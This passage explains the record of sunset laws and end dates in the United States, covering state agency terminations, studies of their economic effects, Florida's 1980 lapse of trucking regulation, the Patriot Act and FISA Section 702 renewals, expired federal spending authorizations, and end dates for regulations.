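States terminated agencies quickly at first under their sunset laws. Common Cause's 1982 survey counted 271 boards and agencies terminated in the six years since Colorado's law. Kearney put the total at 325 by January 1989. So 83 percent of the terminations came in the first six years, and the rate fell from about 45 a year to about eight. The two surveys may have defined terminations differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

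Part of the reason is that the first reviews dealt with a backlog. A state that had never examined its boards systematically probably had some that no longer met or had nothing to do, and closing them left fewer for later reviews to close. Quandt, in his summary for the Archbridge Institute, adds that agencies learned how to survive reviews, which then became routine.

The repeals must also have contributed to the national slowdown, because a state that stops reviewing agencies stops adding to the total. Illinois had ended 50 agencies and Arkansas 28 by the time of Kearney's count, and both were among the states that had dropped or suspended their laws. Texas kept its process, and about the same share of its reviews ended in closure or merger in 2006–2013 as on average since 1977. This suggests that the slowdown was not inevitable, although the Texas senator Gonzalo Barrientos had conceded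 years earlier that the process no longer ended many agencies.

Closing agencies did not necessarily make state governments smaller. Florida ended 90 agencies under its sunset law, one of the highest totals in the country, but created 104 new ones over the same period. The legislature might have created as many or more without the law, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the law worked. The number of closures also doesn't reflect their importance. One Florida expiry in 1980 removed an entire system of trucking regulation, which mattered far more than closing an inactive board.

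In 1982, only a sixth of the states with sunset laws reported sizable savings to Common Cause. O. H. Harris, a Texas senator who had served twice on the Sunset Advisory Commission, eventually proposed abolishing it because he thought it had outlived its usefulness.

### Spending and regulation

Researchers have compared states with and without sunset laws to measure the laws' overall effect. These comparisons are hard to interpret because states chose whether to adopt the laws, and a state where the legislature is weak or regulation is unpopular may differ from its neighbors in many other ways.

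Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, used data on state spending and employment. In a simple comparison, states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When he tried to isolate the effect of the laws, he found that they lowered spending and raised the level of services. He attributed the improvement to legislators supervising officials more closely, because states that reviewed more agencies had the strongest results and agency closures seemed to explain little of it.

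Waller's explanation fits the Texas record, where most reviews change agencies without ending them. His result depends on how well his analysis separated the law from other influences on state spending, since the simple comparison showed no clear effect.

Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, examined whether sunset provisions reduce regulation by comparing all 50 states at one point in time. They used six measures of how much each state regulates: a *Forbes* magazine ranking, enforcement spending, the number of regulations challenged in state supreme courts, the number the courts overturned, and two counts of new rules, which covered only 28 states. For each measure, they estimated the separate effects of 15 features of state procedure, such as cost-benefit analysis, review by the attorney general and sunset provisions.

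States with sunset provisions had less regulation on all six measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The estimated reduction in new rules per resident was about a quarter of the level predicted for a state with none of the 15 features. The result held when Sobel and Dove controlled for unemployment, income, education and voting patterns. When they used totals instead of figures per resident and controlled for population separately, only three of the six differences remained significant.

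The two rule counts are the weakest part of this evidence. The analysis estimates the effects of 15 features and a baseline from only 28 states, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom, or eight after adding the four background factors. With so few, adding or dropping one or two unusual states can change the results considerably.

Sobel and Dove found that states with sunset provisions had less regulation. They considered whether heavily regulated states were more likely to adopt strict review, but reasoned that sunset provisions would then appear alongside more regulation. However, states whose voters and legislators dislike regulation may pass fewer rules and also adopt sunset provisions, which would produce the same pattern. A comparison at a single point in time cannot rule this out. Fewer rules also would not prove that the laws had improved government, since some regulations do more good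 than harm.

### The claim of a large rise in income

In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) summarize their 2025 *Journal of Regulatory Economics* study, which uses state data going back to 1963. They estimate that sunset provisions raised a state's economic output (GDP) per person by $14,000 in 2022 dollars, or 59.8 percent.

They reached this figure using difference-in-differences. Suppose income per person rises from $30,000 to $40,000 over ten years in a state that adopts a sunset law, and from $30,000 to $36,000 in similar states without one. The estimated effect of the law is the extra $4,000. This estimate is correct only if the adopting state would otherwise have grown at the same pace as the others, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Quandt and Jones adjust for some differences between states, so they assume that states with similar characteristics would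 have grown at the same pace without the law.

They also used synthetic control, which separately compares each adopting state's income after the law with that of a weighted average of other states whose income had followed a similar path before it. Only Tennessee had a robust result. Its gain of about $3,000 per person was much smaller than the average gain from the other method.

Quandt's Archbridge Institute summary gives a lower average gain of about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. He reports that the gains taper off after about five years and that some groups of adopting states show small or negative effects. When he and Jones left out states without good matches, the average effect became "meaningfully smaller", which he takes to mean that a subset of states drove the largest estimates. He says the evidence is strongest over the short to medium term.

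Even the 27 percent estimate is hard to believe. It would mean that income per person grew about 2.4 percentage points faster every year for a decade, more than doubling the usual American rate of roughly 2 percent. By 1989 the 36 adopting states had closed an average of about nine agencies each, most of them small, which seems unlikely to raise a state's income by a quarter. The savings Texas reports since 1985 average less than $2 a year per Texan.

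A supporter could argue that the gains came from lighter regulation, which would not show up in budget savings. If so, the clearest evidence should come from states where individual rules expire, but only four states in the study have such laws. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's law was too recent to assess fully.

Tennessee's result has problems too. Its rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, but Sobel and Dove report that the legislature renews nearly all of them and let only one lapse between 2005 and 2010. The threat of expiry might still persuade officials to write better rules, but nobody has shown that it did. Sobel and Dove also date the law to 1982, while the Cicero Institute's *New Research* dates it to 1991. If the earlier date is right for the provision being tested, the comparison treats nine years under the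 law as years without it.

Oil may explain some of the average gain. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas all passed sunset laws in 1976 or 1977. Alaska's main oil pipeline opened in 1977, and the price of oil more than doubled between 1978 and 1980 before falling back during the 1980s. An economy that followed oil prices would have grown fast in the first years after adoption and then slowed, much like the effect Quandt describes. Unless the study's adjustments fully account for oil, its estimate of the sunset laws' effect would include some of the boom.

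Quandt's employer also has an interest in the answer. He is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for changes in state policy and had already argued for sunset requirements in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). The institute presented the study under the heading "The Evidence Is In" and called it the most rigorous test so far, but Quandt's own summary is more cautious. The institute's views do not make the estimates wrong. Quandt and Jones have published their data and code, so other researchers can test whether the gains hold without the oil states and with a different starting date for Tennessee.

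## Florida's trucking regulation, which lapsed in 1980

On 1 July 1980 Florida stopped regulating who could run a trucking company and what it could charge. A 1976 sunset law had scheduled the state's trucking law for repeal on that date, and the two chambers of the legislature failed to agree on a replacement. According to Deffenbaugh and Hayman (1980), in *Motor Carrier Deregulation in Florida*, Florida was the first state to deregulate trucking. Deffenbaugh had staffed the state Senate's review of the law. Researchers surveyed the affected businesses soon afterwards, so the effects of this lapse are easier to study than the effects of sunset laws on a whole state's economy.

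### What the 1929 law did

Railroads facing new competition from trucks pressed for regulation across the country, and Florida passed its law in 1929. A company that carried goods or passengers for pay needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" from the state's railroad commission, later renamed the Public Service Commission. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1931 because it put the same obligations on companies that served the public and companies that worked under private contracts. Florida passed a replacement the same year.

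If a certified company already served a route or territory, the commission could certify another only if the existing service was inadequate. This rule stayed almost unchanged until 1980. In a 1965 case, a shipper testified that it would rather haul its own freight than use the certified companies, and the commission let the shipper's preferred company expand. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the decision because nobody had proved the existing service inadequate.

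The commission had to notify every certified company on any part of a proposed route, and any of them could force a hearing by protesting. Applicants often settled protests by giving up some routes or types of freight. Some certificates therefore required roundabout routes or barred trucks from loading in certain places, which could leave them empty on the return trip. In 1977 the commission granted 12.5 percent of new companies' applications as filed, not counting local haulers that a court ruling had just brought under the law. It granted 42.2 percent as filed for companies that already held certificates.

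The commission also approved rates. It usually considered a company's earnings reasonable if operating costs took up 90 to 95 percent of its revenue. Ten rate bureaus, which were groups of competitors that proposed prices together, filed for about 70 percent of the companies with rates on record. Of 1,200 routine filings between January 1978 and October 1979, 1,184 took effect without any action by the commission, so in practice the companies largely set their own prices.

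Seventy-two armed investigators enforced the law. They made 5,339 arrests in 1978, 2,313 of them for operating without the proper authority. The law exempted farm produce, businesses that carried their own goods and several other kinds of transport. A case study in the Alaska Legislature's *HLAB Sunset Legislation*, a file of committee papers, cites a Florida House report that the commission regulated only a fifth of the state's trucks.

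### The review

Florida's Regulatory Reform Act of 1976 covered only the businesses and professions that the state licensed or regulated. Legislative committees had to begin reviewing each law two years before its repeal date, and the legislature could renew it for less than six years at a time. The act set six questions for the review:

1. Would the absence of regulation significantly harm public health, safety or welfare?
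2. Is the regulation reasonably related to protecting them?
3. Could a less restrictive method protect the public adequately?
4. Does the regulation raise the cost of goods or services, and by how much?
5. Is that added cost worse for the public than the harm that regulation prevents?
6. Are all parts of the regulation designed solely to protect the public, and is that their main effect?

The 1929 law did badly on the sixth question, because its central rule protected companies that were already in business. In November 1978 the state's auditor general concluded that many parts of the industry needed no economic regulation and that the state was approving cartel prices, which cost the public money. He suggested a possible exception for companies that combined small shipments from many customers, because they needed expensive terminals and their customers could not easily buy a truck instead.

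The industry's defenders argued that open competition would bring ruinous price wars and that small towns would lose the service that certified companies had to provide. Their opponents replied that a large company would gain little by pricing below cost to drive out a rival, because a new one would appear as soon as the company raised its prices again. The commission itself proposed looser rules, and its chairman, Robert Mann, told senators that he personally wanted to go much further.

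On 18 February 1980, fourteen representatives of trucking companies and their customers asked the Senate Commerce Committee to keep regulation. A tour bus operator and a man whose application the commission had delayed told the committee their complaints about the system, and Common Cause called for major reform. The committee had earlier considered dropping the rule that protected existing companies, but kept it and approved its bill unanimously.

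The House committee first invited economists and other transport experts, several of whom favored much less regulation. The committee decided that supporters of the existing system had not proved that the state needed it.

### Two bills and no law

The full Senate surprised lobbyists on 9 April when it adopted, by one vote, an amendment that allowed the commission to consider only an applicant's fitness and finances. The amendment also barred rate bureaus from filing rates and let companies change prices without prior approval, although the commission could still order changes later. The amended bill passed 29 to 7.

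The House passed its own bill by 90 votes to 12 on 9 May. This bill also opened the industry to any fit applicant, but it ended all rate control on 1 January 1981. It extended the commission's safety powers to previously exempt trucks, while the Senate wanted to move safety enforcement to another department.

Senator Kenneth MacKay, who had proposed the fitness amendment, then worked out a compromise based on the House bill. The Senate committee added a rule that companies had to be incorporated and have their main place of business in Florida. The bill also required companies to file every rate change with the commission ten days in advance, and this requirement would continue indefinitely after the commission lost its power over rates. Some people saw the filing rule as a legal way for competitors to signal their prices to one another. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 4 June.

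The House rejected the changes and asked the Senate to withdraw them or negotiate. The Senate chose to negotiate, but the House never appointed its negotiators. Legislative leaders left trucking out of a special session that began on 9 June. The governor added vehicle safety to the agenda, and the legislature moved the investigators to the Department of Transportation. The rest of the law expired on 1 July.

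Deffenbaugh and Hayman doubt that any one person can fully explain the failure, but they infer that the House's majority and leaders preferred complete deregulation to the Senate's final bill. The case study in the Alaska file describes the lapse as a "mutual objective" of both houses. The votes do not support this, since each chamber had passed a bill that kept some regulation. The study's own timetable also lists the Senate's first bill as continuing rate regulation.

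The deadline made it easier for the House to reject the Senate's bill. If the trucking law had been permanent, rejecting the bill would have kept the old rules, which the House had just voted overwhelmingly to replace. The House would then have had good reason to accept the Senate's version. With repeal less than four weeks away, it could reject the bill and get complete deregulation. Unlike in the worked voting example, the default gave one chamber a reason to disagree.

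Without a deadline, the legislature might never have voted on trucking. The Senate committee that knew the subject best had wanted to keep the rule protecting existing companies, but it had to produce a bill before the law expired, and that requirement brought the question to the floor.

The industry was divided over the outcome. Thomas Webb of the Florida Trucking Association opposed total deregulation. But William Smalley, who ran a trucking company, had mainly feared a system that let anyone enter the business while still partly regulating existing companies, and he was pleased that the whole law lapsed.

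### What remained after the lapse

After the repeal, companies that offered to carry goods for the public again came under the common law, the older rules made by courts. They had to serve all customers, charge reasonable prices and pay for goods lost or damaged in their care. Customers now had to enforce these duties in court. A stronger state antitrust law took effect on 1 October 1980, and the legislature set aside $100,000 for cases arising from trucking deregulation.

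Other protections disappeared without a replacement. The commission had required most trucking companies to carry liability insurance of $100,000 per person injured and $300,000 per accident. The general traffic law required $10,000 and $20,000, and only from people who had already had a serious accident or been convicted of certain offenses. Truck brokers, who match freight with trucks, no longer had to post a bond of at least $10,000. It was also unclear whether cities could now regulate trucking within their limits. A replacement bill could have settled these matters.

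Florida rewrote its sunset law in 1981. It lengthened the maximum renewal to ten years and shortened the wind-down from a year to 30 days. It also changed the sixth question to ask whether any part of the regulation was designed mainly to benefit the business it regulated.

### What shippers and truckers reported

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated trucking between states, studied Florida six months after the lapse. Beilock and Freeman (1983), in *Motor Carrier Deregulation*, report its main results alongside their own surveys. About 21 percent of the businesses receiving freight told the ICC that more service was available, and 4 percent said there was less. For businesses sending freight, the figures were 16.5 and 1.4 percent. Most noticed no change. The results on lost freight are unclear. In the published table, far more businesses report increased losses than reduced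 ones, but Beilock and Freeman count the result as an improvement, so the table's labels may be reversed.

Beilock and Freeman surveyed trucking companies and their customers in May and June 1981. They received 98 usable replies from trucking companies and 160 from businesses that ship or receive freight, although their tables include only 144 of these businesses. Of those businesses, 27 percent said service had improved, 9 percent said it had declined and 63 percent saw little change or a mixed picture. Of the trucking companies, 80 percent said competition had increased, 42 percent said deregulation had reduced their profits and 30 percent said it had raised them.

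Stegelin, Beilock and Freeman also surveyed 110 truck brokers by telephone in February 1982 for *The Effects of Florida Motor Carrier Deregulation on Agricultural Transport*. The groups disagreed about whether the state should regulate trucking again.

| Group | Replies | Preferred deregulation | Preferred regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that ship or receive freight | 144 | 53% | 10% |
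| Businesses with their own trucks | 52 | 67% | 10% |
| Household movers | 31 | 55% | 29% |
| Other trucking companies | 67 | 30% | 55% |
| Agricultural truck brokers | 110 | 25% | 49% |

The customers' answers differ sharply from the February 1980 testimony, when businesses that used trucks joined the industry in defending regulation. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the results. But trucking companies also had much more reason than the average customer to bring friendly witnesses to a hearing, which fits Olson's argument about small groups.

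Small towns seem not to have lost service, although the evidence is thin. Only 20 of the businesses that answered were in rural areas. Eight of them said service had improved and one said it had declined. The ICC found that most trucking companies still listed small communities among the places they served. The companies started to favor large shipments, though, so small and rural customers probably gained less than big ones.

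Some families may have paid more to move after deregulation. About 65 percent of household movers said their rates had risen more than they would have under regulation. Beilock and Freeman did not survey the families who hired movers, because they drew their sample of customers from a directory of major businesses.

Many brokers complained that the end of bonding had let in "fly-by-night" competitors who hired inexperienced drivers or failed to pay them. Established brokers had an interest in keeping newcomers out, but a bond also protects truckers who can't easily check whether a broker will pay.

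The surveys measure opinions, and their design affects the results. The trucking companies surveyed came from a trade association's 1980 membership list, which left out companies that entered the business after the lapse and would have been more likely to support it. Companies that had closed by 1981 also could not answer. The question on rates is the weakest part, because Beilock and Freeman report that 59 percent of customers thought rates had risen less than they would have under regulation, but their table indicates that customers were not asked whether rates had risen more.

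### Separating Florida's lapse from national changes

President Jimmy Carter signed the Motor Carrier Act, which loosened federal trucking regulation, the day Florida's law expired. The Interstate Commerce Commission had already been relaxing its rules for several years. *State Regulatory Responses to Federal Motor Carrier Reregulation* (Freeman and Beilock, 1983) reports that the commission handled almost 87,000 applications in fiscal 1980 and the next six months. It granted, at least in part, 99.1 percent of those it decided on their merits. Econlib's *Trucking Deregulation* reports that national rates for full truckloads fell between 1977 and 1982. With more trucks crossing into Florida, competition might have increased there even if the state law had survived.

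The ICC also surveyed businesses in small communities in ten other states, most of which still had their own trucking rules. The vast majority of these businesses said service was at least as good as before the federal act. The federal changes could therefore have caused much of what Florida businesses noticed.

The economy also makes the effects of deregulation harder to measure. According to a 1982 analysis available from the Cato Institute, industrial production fell sharply in 1980, recovered weakly and fell again in late 1981. When there is less freight to carry, truckers compete harder for it, which lowers rates and profits as deregulation would. The second drop came after the survey of trucking companies and their customers but before the survey of brokers. Several brokers said they could not separate the effects of deregulation from those of the weak economy and the January 1982 freeze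 that damaged Florida's crops.

Measured rates are better evidence than opinions, but few are available for Florida. The ICC examined eight routes and found that rates fell substantially during the first year, despite inflation and changing energy prices. The results that Beilock and Freeman report do not include a comparison with similar routes in a state that kept its regulation.

Daniel and Kleit's *Disentangling Regulatory Policy* (1994) made that kind of comparison across 39 states, using 1987 rates. It matched each route within a state with a route of similar length from the same city to a similar-sized city in another state. Because both routes start in the same place and are subject to the same national economic conditions, the comparison removes much of what confounds the Florida surveys. For small shipments, strict limits on new companies raised rates by more than 20 percent, and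 strict rate regulation raised them by more than 5 percent. For full truckloads, strict rate regulation raised rates by more than 32 percent, while limits on new companies had no significant effect.

Daniel and Kleit left Florida out of their study because it had already deregulated. If Florida's entry rule had worked like the strict rules elsewhere, ending it would have cut the price of a small shipment by about a sixth. This estimate is rough because the researchers used published rates with estimated discounts, and states that kept strict rules may have differed in other ways. Their truckload result is less certain, since only about a quarter of truckloads moved at the type of rate they studied.

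Few states followed Florida. A U.S. Department of Transportation study estimated that ending trucking regulation in 20 states would save $2.9 billion a year in 1988 dollars, yet 42 states still regulated trucking in 1994. Since 36 states had passed sunset laws by 1981, at least 28 of those 42 had passed one. Some of these laws may not have covered trucking, and some states had since repealed theirs.

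## Federal laws with end dates: surveillance powers and programs funded after they lapse

Florida's trucking law ended on schedule because the two chambers of the legislature could not agree on a replacement. Federal end dates rarely stop a law or program. Congress usually extends an expiring law shortly before the date, and it keeps funding many programs after their end dates pass.

### The Patriot Act's expiring powers

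Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The act widened the government's powers to tap phones, search property and demand records. The Bush administration wanted the powers to be permanent, but members of the House insisted on an end date. The final bill, which passed the Senate 98 to 1, set 16 of the act's provisions to expire on 31 December 2005.

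Four years later, senators who wanted more safeguards blocked a renewal bill, and Congress needed two short extensions before it passed a compromise in March 2006. It made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent but kept an end date for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and for Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" with a secret court order. A 2004 power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group had the same end date. Congress extended all three powers four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing them.

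In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that the government was using Section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorize the program.

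The three powers were due to expire on 1 June 2015. The House had voted 338 to 88 for the USA FREEDOM Act, which would renew them but end the bulk collection of phone records. Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell wanted to extend the powers unchanged but could not get the votes, and they lapsed. The next day the Senate passed the House bill by 67 votes to 32. Under the bill, phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could ask for those connected to a particular suspect.

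If Section 215 had been permanent, McConnell could have kept the program by declining to schedule a vote. Because it was due to expire, he needed a bill, and the only one that could pass contained the reform. But Congress had already extended the law four times without reform, when most of the public did not know how the government was using it.

The three powers were next due to expire in December 2019, but Congress used a temporary funding bill to extend them to 15 March 2020. The House passed a renewal shortly before that date, but the Senate did not, and the powers expired. Investigators could still use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse. In May the Senate passed its own version, but President Trump threatened a veto, House leaders canceled a vote on it, and the powers stayed expired. Of the 16 provisions that originally had an end date, two eventually ended, more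 than 18 years after they passed.

### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) also began with a temporary law. FISA, passed in 1978, generally requires the government to convince a special court that each person it wants to monitor is probably a foreign power or its agent. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration collected some international communications without going to the court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the administration sought the court's approval after the program came to light in 2005, found the resulting requirements too slow, and asked Congress for a new law. In August 2007 Congress passed a 180-day law, which expired in February 2008. That July Congress replaced it with Section 702, which remained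 law for almost 18 years.

Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could approve them for up to a year. The agencies could then order American phone and internet companies to cooperate. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the news report *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

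When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI can search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant, and this practice has dominated every recent renewal debate.

| Date of law | New end date | Changes to the power |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | December 2012 | Created Section 702 |
| December 2012 | December 2017 | None |
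| January 2018 | December 2023 | Rules for searching the data |
| December 2023, in the annual defense bill | April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | Extensive, including new limits on FBI searches |
| Spring 2026, short extensions | June 2026 | None |

The 2024 law made 56 changes, by CyberScoop's count. It required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for Americans' data and made the FBI report how many it ran. It also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But it also let agencies collect information on drug trafficking and demand help from many more businesses, including some that only had access to communications equipment.

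Before passing the 2024 law, the House voted 212 to 212 on an amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data. A tie defeats an amendment, so critics fell one vote short of adding their main demand to a bill that the program's supporters needed.

FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The end date accounts for only part of the drop, because the 2024 law mostly codified approval rules the FBI had already adopted. The counts may also be incomplete. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

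### The lapse of June 2026

In 2026 Congress postponed Section 702's April end date to 12 June while it looked for an agreement. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the section until April 2029. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House bill included criminal penalties for deliberately breaking the search rules. It also included an unrelated ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill.

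The House then rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218 on 11 June. Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official appointed by Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. Trump had by then chosen Jay Clayton for the permanent job, but *House vote puts Section 702 on brink of lapse* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Democrats wanted a promise that Pulte would not serve even temporarily. The law expired on 12 June, although Congress had not decided that the surveillance should end and a majority of the House had voted to continue it six weeks earlier.

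Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force last until their own expiry dates. On 17 March the court had approved the program for another year, so agencies could keep collecting for about nine months after the law ended. Texas similarly gives an expired agency an extra year to finish its business, but the NSA did not have to start shutting anything down.

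Under the law's transition rules, orders to companies remain binding, the court can punish a company that disobeys, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. These rules make refusal risky, though some commentators predicted that companies would stop cooperating. In 2008 the court also ruled that orders issued under the 180-day law survived its expiry. In November Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, but he still wanted a renewal soon in case companies began to refuse.

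The long transition limited the immediate effects of a lapse, which may be why Congress let it happen. Congress will face pressure again as March 2027 approaches, because after that the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, which would be hard to obtain for hundreds of thousands of people. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could return the program to roughly its position before 2007, when it ran without the court.

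### Renewal inside another bill

Section 702 was still expired in early December 2026, and its supporters were trying to revive it before January, when Democrats would take control of both chambers of Congress after winning the midterm elections. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned the administration that a renewal early in 2027 would produce "a very different 702". Senator Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, said the only way to renew it in 2026 was to attach it to a larger bill.

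The most likely candidate was the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to add Section 702 to the bill during the final negotiations between the two chambers. At that stage, members can usually vote only for or against the whole bill, so they would not get a separate vote on a warrant requirement. More than 25 civil liberties groups wrote to congressional leaders in November to object, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

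Supporters had used this method in December 2023, but it was less certain to work three years later. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed it, and Trump had said he would reject a renewal unless Congress also passed his elections bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that disputes over the war with Iran and the defense bill's cost had put that bill at risk, and that negotiators were considering attaching it to a funding bill due by 11 December.

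Legislators also lacked information they needed to judge the program. The court's March ruling remained secret, although the law required the government to publish it or a summary by 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the ruling until it had secured a renewal. Before 2013, Congress had likewise extended Section 215 while the government kept its main use of the law secret. An end date can make legislators vote, but the officials whose power is up for renewal often control what legislators know at the time.

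### Did the end dates restrain surveillance?

Critics of temporary laws argue that an end date makes an exceptional power easier to pass. By the time Congress reviews it, they say, officials have built their work around the power and warn of disaster if it lapses. In 2026, for example, the government said that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on Section 702. The 180-day law of 2007 fits this account, and so does the Patriot Act, because 14 of its 16 temporary provisions became permanent at the first review.

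With 98 senators in favor of the Patriot Act, Congress probably would have passed much the same powers permanently, in which case the end date did critics no harm. The end date more likely helped the 2007 law pass, since its short life was a large part of the bargain.

The record of renewals supports the other view better. Congress renewed one of these powers for two years or more in 2006, 2011, 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2024, and it changed the law each time except in 2011 and 2012, both before Snowden's disclosures. Some of the changes expanded surveillance, but the end of bulk collection of phone records and the 2024 search rules restricted it, and both came in bills that the government's supporters needed Congress to pass.

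The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require one. The Senate never voted on the bill, and because the 1986 law had no end date, the rule stayed in place. Critics of Section 702 have never had support that broad, yet they won changes when it came up for renewal in 2018 and 2024.

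### Programs that Congress funds after their end dates

An end date has much less effect on most federal programs than it had on Section 215. Congress usually deals with a program in several laws. An enabling law creates the program and defines what it does, often permanently. A provision called an authorization of appropriations recommends how much money the program should get, often for a fixed number of years. A separate law, the appropriation, provides the money.

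Suppose Congress creates a grant program in 2010 and authorizes $50 million a year for it until 2015. In 2016 the authorization has expired, but the law that created the program is still in force. If that year's appropriation gives the program $60 million, the agency can legally spend it.

House and Senate rules restrict appropriations that lack a current authorization, but both chambers often suspend or waive those rules. A majority that wants to fund a program can usually do so after its authorization expires, so expiry stops only spending that would have lacked support anyway.

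The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) found 1,447 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026. It linked 512 of them to $494 billion in spending that year. It could not trace money for the other 935, but some of those programs may still be funded, since spending bills often do not name the programs they pay for.

An earlier Congressional Budget Office report, *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, put appropriations for activities with expired authorizations at $516 billion. Of that, $320 billion went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than a decade before, the oldest in 1980. Twenty-four laws accounted for $470 billion of the total. The authorization for veterans' medical care, the largest item in recent years, expired in 1998.

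In November 2024 Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had chosen to find spending cuts, misleadingly cited this money as an example of spending that Congress had not authorized. Congress votes for the money each year, and few members would end veterans' medical care because a spending recommendation is out of date. But Congress loses an occasion to revise a program when the committees that know it best can let the date pass without consequence. Decisions then shift to the committees that write spending bills, which have less time to consider how each program works.

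Appropriations also have end dates. If Congress does not pass new ones in time, much of the government must close, so legislators treat funding bills as must-pass. The president can also use the end date to avoid spending money. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets him withhold money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers his request to cancel it. If Congress has not agreed by then, he must spend it. On 25 September 2026 Trump announced the cancellation of $810 million that would expire five days later, while the House was away until November. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that in this situation inaction by Congress ends the spending instead of restoring it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, considers the tactic illegal.

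### Why Congress never passed a general sunset law

In 1976, the year Colorado passed its sunset law, Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine proposed that most federal programs lose their funding authority on a regular schedule unless Congress reviewed and renewed them. The Senate passed a version by 87 votes to 1 in October 1978, but the House never voted on it. Representative Kevin Brady of Texas later proposed a federal commission modeled on his state's, but his bills also failed.

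Committee chairs had little reason to accept a schedule that someone else had set. Supporters of every program would have had to defend it at each review, and a determined minority in the Senate could have blocked some renewals. The workload was another obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office counted 308 authorizations due to expire during 2026, or about six a week. One bill can renew many of them, but Congress has not kept up even with the end dates it chose itself.

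A federal sunset law would also be weaker than it looks, because no Congress can bind the next one, and a later Congress could fund an expired program by saying so in an appropriation. States have the same problem in principle, but a state agency that loses its legal existence needs a new law to regain its powers. Muskie's plan relied mostly on cutting off funding, and Congress already waives its rules against funding expired programs.

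### End dates for regulations

Federal agencies write far more rules than Congress writes laws, and the executive branch has made two attempts to give those rules end dates. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless the department reviewed them on time. The law already required agencies to review rules with a large effect on small businesses within ten years, but the department argued that agencies often failed to do so.

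The rule would have made a regulation's expiry depend on whether the department reviewed it in time, whatever the review concluded. This would have given officials a strong reason to look at old regulations, but a useful food safety regulation could have disappeared because an understaffed office missed a deadline. Santa Clara County in California and several other groups sued in March 2021. The Biden administration postponed the rule before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022, partly because the reviews would have taken staff away from other work.

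In April 2025, Trump returned to the idea with an executive order telling several agencies to put end dates on energy regulations. Existing rules would expire after about a year unless the agency asked for public comment and then extended them, for up to five years at a time. The order exempted permitting systems established by statute. In October 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, proposed end dates for several dozen of its regulations.

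Both plans raise a legal question that state sunset laws avoid. A legislature can end its own laws as it likes, but a federal agency that repeals a rule must normally explain why and consider public comments on that rule. An agency that sets hundreds of rules to expire in advance has not given a reason for ending any one of them. The agency also controls renewal, so an administration that dislikes a regulation can end it by doing nothing. When Congress puts an end date on a law, Congress decides whether to renew it.

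## Term limits for state legislators and for presidents

A term limit replaces the person in an office, but the office keeps its powers and budget, most of the staff stay, and the same party often keeps the seat. A term limit therefore weakens an institution's hold on power only to the extent that the hold depended on the person who leaves.

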